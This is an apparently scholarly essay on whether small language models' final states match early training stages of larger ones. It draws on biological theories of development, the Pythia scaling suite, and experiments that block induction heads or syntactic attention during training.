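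Late in training, loss on this text rose again in the smaller models, while any such rise in the larger models was too small to distinguish from noise. Belrose and colleagues speculate that all models learn simple n-gram statistics first, and that small models later lose them to make room for something else. If they are right, a small model that runs out of room discards some of what it learned first, so its finished state isn't a point on the large model's path.

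Theories of compression offer a more general reason for size and data to have similar effects. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training data. This description has two parts, one for the model and one for what the model fails to predict. A complex feature lengthens the first part, so it is worth learning only if it shortens the second part by more.

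Suppose feature A adds 50 bits to the model and saves 0.01 bits per training example, while feature B adds 400 bits and saves 0.02. A is worth having once there are 5,000 examples, and B once there are 20,000. With 10,000 examples, an ideal learner uses only A. It also uses only A if it has plenty of examples but only 100 bits of room. Limited data and limited room both favour the feature that saves more for each bit it adds to the model, so unlike the quantization model, this account allows for features of different sizes.

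Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from simple to complex features in the predicted order on a partly artificial benchmark. Their theory concerns the amount of training data, so extending it to limited model capacity is only an inference. The theory also describes ideal learners that have finished learning from their data, so it may not apply to a large model stopped partway through training.

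Some evidence suggests that small language models follow the same course as larger ones but go less far along it. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats pretraining as a form of compression, and finds that the hidden states of OLMo 2 models first expand and then compress. The 7B and 32B models came close to the theoretical limit for compression, but the 1B model did not. A 1.7B model from another family, SmolLM2, followed a similar course to the 1B model and also stayed short of the limit, even though it had trained on 11 trillion tokens and the 1B model on only 4 trillion. Two smaller SmolLM2 models showed little compression, but their earliest available checkpoints come rather late in training, so they may have gone through some of these changes before then.

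### Loss curves with the same shape

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a regularity in the loss of models of different sizes. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and on small pictures turned into sequences of tokens. They trained each model for the time that makes the best use of compute at its size, so the larger ones trained for longer.

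They then rescaled each model's loss curve by subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, dividing the rest by its value at the end of training, and plotting the result against the share of training completed. The curves for all the sizes nearly coincided. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the rescaled curves for different sizes were closer to each other late in training than the unscaled curves of two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed.

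The basic shape follows from the same kind of formula as Chinchilla's. Choose units so that the avoidable loss of a model with p parameters after t tokens is t^−μ + p^−ν, where μ and ν are constants. With the best use of compute, the loss from limited training at the end of a run is always the same multiple, r, of the loss from limited size. After a share x of its training, a model's avoidable loss, divided by its final value, is then

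(r x^−μ + 1) / (r + 1)

The result does not depend on the number of parameters. If r is 1 and μ is 0.3, for example, every model that is a tenth of the way through training has about 1.5 times its final avoidable loss.

These overlapping curves line up models that are equally far through their own training. An endpoint match instead pairs a finished small model with a partly trained large one, so the overlap isn't evidence that large models pass through the finished states of small ones. Two models at the same point on the rescaled curve usually have different losses, and the curve doesn't show which tokens either model predicts well.

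The result doesn't apply directly to Pythia either, because every Pythia model trained on the same number of tokens. Using the published Chinchilla constants, the 410M model's avoidable loss a tenth of the way through training is about 1.3 times its final value, and the 12B model's is about 1.6 times, so their rescaled curves should not overlap. In their own experiments, Qiu and colleagues found that the curves stopped overlapping when they lengthened the larger models' training too much or didn't adjust the learning rate for model size.

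## Which biological comparison fits, and what may be inferred about training?

Measurements of real language models favour von Baer's account, in which small and large models start alike and then diverge, although nobody has yet compared checkpoints in the way that would test it best. We can't tell which biological account fits from the theories of why size and training time might have similar effects.

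### The four predictions

Haeckel's account predicts that a large model passes through everything the finished small model has learned, and does so early in training. Large models do reach a small model's final loss after much less text. But the late decline of the smallest Pythia models is strong evidence against the rest of the prediction. Godey and colleagues found that these models' output layers collapse towards the end of training, while those of the larger models never do. If the collapse affects what the small models predict, as it probably does, no checkpoint of a large model can match them closely. This evidence covers only the smallest models, and the published comparisons are too coarse to test the prediction for finished models of 410M parameters or more.

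Small models don't always collapse, though. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on the same passages from the Pile in different orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the passages by a measure of their vocabulary, such as how varied the verbs were. In random order, the output layers of models up to 160M parameters became sharply more concentrated late in runs of 300 billion tokens, and loss got worse at about the same time. This late change didn't appear in the sorted orders. A 160M model's finished state therefore depends on the order of its text, and a supporter of Haeckel's account would have to say which finished state a large model passes through.

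Von Baer's account predicts that development starts with shared, general features and then diverges. The n-gram phases fit this well, because every model starts from word frequencies and the larger ones move further away from them. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov and colleagues still found this pattern when they separated the influence of word frequency from that of 5-gram probability.

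The n-gram results can't distinguish von Baer's account from truncated development, because a small model that simply stopped early would also stay closer to word frequencies. The two accounts differ on whether the small model goes on to develop features of its own. The late collapse and the 70M model's partial loss of induction suggest that it does, so the strongest evidence against Haeckel is also the strongest evidence for von Baer. But von Baer's fourth rule also implies that a large model should resemble an unfinished small model more than a finished one, and nobody has measured this.

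Truncated development, the axolotl's pattern, predicts that small and large models change at about the same steps and that the small ones then hardly change. A few measures fit this prediction. Oh and Schuler's smallest models, for example, reach the point where they best predict human reading times and then stay there. But Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that the layers of the smallest Pythia models keep changing for most of the run. Even if high learning rates explain some of that change, truncation does not hold as a general account.

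The last prediction, drawn from Piaget, was that models learn in a similar order because similar outside constraints act on all of them. If the training text is the constraint, changing the text should change the order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* comes closest to testing this by comparing Amber and Crystal, two 7B models from the same project. Amber's training text was mainly natural language, while Crystal's had much more code. The orders in which they learned tasks still had a rank correlation of 0.87, although ties among the tasks that neither model learned may have raised this figure.

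Model design doesn't seem to matter much either, judging by the close agreement between transformers, Mamba and RWKV models. If neither the mix of text nor the design makes much difference, the main constraint may be the prediction task, as Michaelov and colleagues suggest. That would support Piaget's idea of a shared constraint, though the constraint would come from the task and the broad statistics of language rather than from any particular collection of text.

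### Where the comparison breaks down

The models in a scaling suite are like siblings, since none descends from another. Training adjusts each model's weights using only that model's own errors, so the 12B model inherits nothing from the 160M model.

Haeckel's law depended on new stages appearing at the end of an ancestor's development and on the older stages speeding up. The 12B model's training is not the 160M model's training with a stage added at the end. Both models train for 143,000 steps, and the 12B model is larger from the first step. Even a perfect endpoint match in Pythia would therefore need a different explanation.

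All models in a suite such as Pythia are trained on the same text with the same objective. Animals can resemble each other because they share an ancestor, or because they live in similar conditions, as sharks and dolphins do. The resemblance between a small and a large Pythia model is closer to the second case, and some of it should appear even without a law of development. It is therefore weaker evidence of a deep connection than a resemblance between two embryos.

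Von Baer's rules fit the data better, but they don't carry over exactly either. Pythia models have no ancestors, so calling a feature "general" has to mean something like "useful for many predictions" rather than "ancient".

Developers could make a large model actually descend from a small one by copying the finished small model's weights into it, setting the extra weights to zero and continuing training. The large model would begin with the small one's outputs, so it would pass through the small model's finished state, but only because developers had started it there.

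### His's objection

Wilhelm His argued that if forces inside an embryo fold it into shape, we don't need an ancestor to explain the folds. This objection applies more strongly to language models. Biologists still needed ancestry to explain why a mammal inherits a pattern of growth that produces pharyngeal arches. The models in a scaling suite learn in similar ways because their developers gave them the same text, the same task and nearly the same design. Saying that a 12B model behaves like a 160M one because large models recapitulate small ones only restates the resemblance.

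However, nobody has shown that the statistics of text and gradient descent (the step-by-step correction of weights) produce the whole order of learning in a real language model. Like His's leather strips and rubber tubes, the exact solution for linear networks shows that a simple process could produce the pattern, but not that the same process does so in Pythia. Experiments that change the training and measure the effect on the order of learning are better evidence than either.

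The resemblance can also be useful even if it explains nothing. If finished small models closely matched early checkpoints of large ones, a researcher could use less compute to study a behaviour in the small model, then know roughly when in the large model's training to look for it.

### The case for evolutionary thinking

Evolution can help explain neural networks at the level of algorithms. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) treats each year's published algorithms as a population. The algorithms vary, later ones take features from earlier ones, and some features spread while others disappear. The paper counts training a model, along with writing and running the code, as development. Algorithms therefore descend from one another, while the models of different sizes in a suite are variants of one algorithm.

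This gives recapitulation a more literal meaning. A researcher could ask whether a model trained with a newer method passes through the finished state of a model trained with the older method that the newer one was based on. Elgaar and Amiri describe OLMo 2's training as a long first stage followed by a shorter one with more high-quality text. They report that OLMo 3 added a third stage for long passages. Adding a stage at the end resembles Haeckel's mechanism, but only in the plan of training. It doesn't show that an OLMo 3 model ever behaves like a finished OLMo 2 model, and it has nothing to do with size.

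Kaznatcheev and Kording's most useful idea here is the "deconstraint", a change that lets one part of a system adjust automatically when another part changes. In the body, blood vessels grow towards tissue that needs oxygen, so a larger limb doesn't need a separate genetic plan for each vessel. Similarly, training adjusts all of a network's weights to one another, so developers can widen the network without working out new weights by hand. This helps explain why a scaling suite is possible. But it doesn't predict that larger models will pass through the smaller ones' finished states, and Kaznatcheev and Kording acknowledge that their account is not yet quantitative.

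Naomi Saphra argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who study only finished models can easily invent plausible stories about why a feature is there. A feature might have been useful early in training and then lost its function, like the human tailbone. It might also depend on an earlier feature, compete with another one, or be a side effect. The finished model may look the same in all of these cases, but checkpoints from its training can help tell them apart.

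One of her examples resembles the question of small and large models. She and her colleagues had trained text classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and the finished classifiers fell into separate clusters that handled new data differently. One cluster might just have been an earlier stage of another, made up of slower runs. The checkpoints showed that classifiers near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others moved to a better cluster. Likewise, a finished small language model could match an earlier stage of a large one, or it could have developed differently, and we can't tell which by looking at finished models alone.

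Saphra accepts that gradient descent is not literally evolution, and that causal claims need interventions as well as observation. The second point matters because people might draw at least five conclusions from the resemblance between small and large models, and most of them need more evidence than the resemblance.

### What sets the order of learning

The first possible conclusion is that the data largely determines the order in which models learn. Finding the same order across the Pythia models wouldn't show this, because they also share a task, an optimiser and most of their design. We need experiments that change only the data.

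Elgaar and Amiri's experiment varied the order in which the text arrives. They took 14 measurements of the weights at each checkpoint of a 14M language model and fitted a statistical model that assigns every checkpoint to one of five phases. The phases came in a shared sequence whether the text was random or sorted, and sorting only changed how long the language model stayed in each phase. The sequence held even though sorting also changed when different subject matter appeared. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, put more computer code near the beginning and more general web text near the end.

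The result suggests that the sequence of phases doesn't come from the order of the text. But the phases describe a very small model's weights, so two runs could go through the same phases while learning particular skills in different orders. The team also fitted one set of five phases to all the runs together, which may hide phases that only one text order produces.

The order of the training text did affect the models' final abilities. Sorting passages by variety of verbs raised accuracy on one kind of question beginning with a word like "who" or "what" by about 9 percentage points on average. The smallest models improved the most, and there was no gain at 410M parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points on average.

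The content of the training text, or what training rewards, probably matters more than when the model sees the text. Wang and Murfet (2026) gave some tokens more weight than others while training a model with only 3 million parameters, and could make induction heads form earlier, later or not at all. This is good evidence that the training signal controls at least one early change. But the same text can have different effects at different times. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that harder text and text on science and technology contribute less early in training and more later. A model probably needs to learn some things before it can learn much from such text.

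The evidence therefore supports the modest conclusion that training data strongly influences whether and when particular abilities appear. To show that data largely determines the order in which many skills appear, researchers would have to vary how common several skills are in the training text, at several model sizes, and find that the order changes as predicted each time.

### Using a small model as a record of a large one

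A finished small model's average results also give a fair idea of a large model's average results early in training, when the large model had the same loss. Models with equal loss have similar average scores on many tasks and predict human reading times about equally well.

This inference is much riskier for a particular answer. Suppose a finished 160M model completes "The capital of Kazakhstan is" with "Moscow". The large model would have made the same mistake during training only if the mistake came from something the two models shared, such as too little knowledge of the region. It could instead come from the small model's late decline or from chance details of its run.

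A first check is to count how many of the ten runs of Pythia 160M make the mistake. If nearly all of them do, chance is an unlikely explanation, and if an earlier checkpoint of the small model also makes it, the late decline probably isn't responsible. If only one run makes it, there is little reason to think a large model ever did. Even a mistake that all the small models make could come from a shortcut that a large model never needs, so it is easier to rule out that a large model once made the mistake than to confirm it.

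This inference is useful mainly where the large model's checkpoints are missing, as they are for the first 8 billion tokens of the 13B and 30B OPT runs that Xia and colleagues studied. Where checkpoints are public, researchers can run them instead. Before relying on the inference, researchers would need to test it successfully on a suite with complete records, comparing individual predictions and allowing for differences between seeds.

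### Blocking an early stage

Every model might learn A before B only because A is easier or more common, so the order alone doesn't show that A is necessary for B. Models don't even always learn the parts of a combined task before the task itself. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, the combination came before both parts in three cases, but all three involved picking out the first letter of a word, so the test of that part may have been harder than it looked. The best way to find out whether an early stage is necessary is to block it and see whether the later stage still appears.

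Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. Early in training, during a steep fall in loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly start to focus on grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model's accuracy rises quickly on BLiMP, the test of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs.

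The team, which included Saphra, added a term to the loss to control this behaviour:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers pairs of words with a direct grammatical link, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises attention to grammatical relations, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

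| Attention to grammatical relations | Loss on missing words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising this attention throughout training made the model worse at grammar. The drop is unlikely to come from the model being weaker overall, because the model rewarded for the same attention had a much higher loss but kept its full BLiMP score. This is fairly strong evidence that the early change helps with grammar.

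Chen and colleagues call the change necessary, which seems too strong. The model with the penalty still achieved about 70% of the normal improvement over the 50% expected from guessing, and they accept that models eventually find other ways to represent some of what they would have learned. The penalty also stayed on until the test, so the result can't show whether the model needed these heads early to learn grammar or only at the end to use it.

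Removing the penalty partway through training gives better evidence about timing. When the team removed it after 3,000 steps, the heads formed sooner than usual and the model did slightly better, though this advantage faded with longer training. When they left the penalty on for much longer, the sudden change never came, even after they removed it. By then the model had adopted another strategy, which began to appear at about step 6,000. The two strategies seem to compete, so missing an early stage can have lasting effects. But removing the penalty late did only limited damage to the model's overall performance. The worst results came from removing it while the other strategy was developing, so a badly timed experiment could make a stage look more important than it is.

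Olsson and colleagues had suggested that the sudden appearance of induction heads early in training underlies much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. A more recent paper, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), found that this stage is not necessary for that ability. The researchers trained a 1B model with Pythia's settings but excluded from the loss any token that the model could have predicted by copying, which removed 31.7% of the tokens. If "Orla Venn" had already appeared in a passage, for example, the model's prediction of "Venn" after a second "Orla" did not count towards the loss.

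After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, while the altered model did so 13.3% of the time. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the altered model's poor copying came from which tokens it ignored, not how many. By the end of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 attention heads had scored above 0.8 for induction at least once, compared with one in the altered model.

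The team then tested tasks that a model can't solve by copying alone. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", for instance, it should answer "late". Across 34 tasks, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. When the team kept the right answer out of the examples, the ordinary model's score fell to 15.1% and the altered one's rose to 22.1%, which suggests that the ordinary model had got some of its answers by copying. Under this stricter test, both models began to learn the tasks at about the same time.

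This kind of learning therefore does not require many induction heads to appear suddenly, at least in models of this size. The altered model still had one strong induction head, so a little induction could still be necessary. Şahin and colleagues also tried a harsher version that removed near-copies too, and the model still learned many of the tasks. Their main results come from one seed, although two further runs and a 2.8B model showed similar trends. Accuracy was low in all the models, so the results might differ on harder tasks.

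Researchers have to test case by case whether a stage is necessary, and the tests so far are narrow. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) points out that studies of induction have typically used artificial tasks, or changed a model's objective or design, rather than changing only the data in a full training run.

None of these experiments tests whether a large model has to pass near a small model's finished state. A researcher could try to test this by penalising a large model for agreeing with the finished small one around the point where their losses match, then removing the penalty. If the large model ended up no worse than usual, large models might pass near the small model's state but wouldn't need to.

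### Equal behaviour and equal mechanism

Two models can behave alike but work differently, because there is often more than one way to do a task. For example, in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of induction head that copy text in the same model. One kind copies single tokens, and the other copies whole words or phrases by their meaning. When the team switched off the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

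Suppose a small model relies mainly on copying tokens and a large one mainly on copying meanings. Both could repeat "the harbour was closed" correctly, so a test using ordinary sentences would not distinguish them. The small model would do better at repeating nonsense such as "zab qirt lomu", because it has no meaning to copy.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in component for copying. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models of the same size, but in one test they had only 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15. This difference comes from a deliberate change in design, so we shouldn't expect one as large between two Pythia models. Still, the result shows that good copying is poor evidence of how many induction heads a model has.

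Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes go through the same broad steps on simple tasks. This is better support for a shared mechanism than any match in outputs. But the team had to look inside the models to learn this, so the finding doesn't show that equal behaviour reliably indicates a shared mechanism. For a matched pair of models, similar evidence would come from making the same change inside both, such as switching off their token-copying heads, and checking that their outputs change in the same way.

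### What comes after the small model stops

The least supported conclusion is that the order in which a small model learns tasks predicts what a larger one will learn next. Even an accurate list of what the small model learned gives no order for the tasks it never learned. If Pythia 410M never passes tests on translation, logic puzzles and long sums, all three are tied for last place. A larger model could learn those three in any order and still match the order of the tasks Pythia 410M did learn.

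The learning-curve forecasts in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* don't solve this problem. They estimate a model's score on one task from the same model's scores on related tasks at the same point in training, which is closer to filling in a missing score than to predicting a later one.

The predictions also got worse when the researchers used only simple tasks to predict combined ones. The average error in predicted accuracy rose by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most models, the predicted curves still had roughly the right shape, so the errors were mostly in the level of accuracy. Forecasts of a large model's harder skills based on a small model's easier ones may therefore be unreliable.

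The tasks a small model fails might still help predict what a larger model will learn first. Suppose the small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% on logic puzzles and 0.01% on long sums. A researcher could predict that a larger model will learn the logic puzzles first, write down similar predictions for many tasks, and then check them against the larger model's checkpoints. The predictions would need to be more accurate than a ranking of tasks by how common they are in the training text, which can be made without a small model.

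Pythia 410M had lost most of its ability to solve Billa's logic puzzles by the end of training, so the finished model alone would have given little reason to expect the 2.8B model to do well. An earlier 410M checkpoint would have been a better guide.
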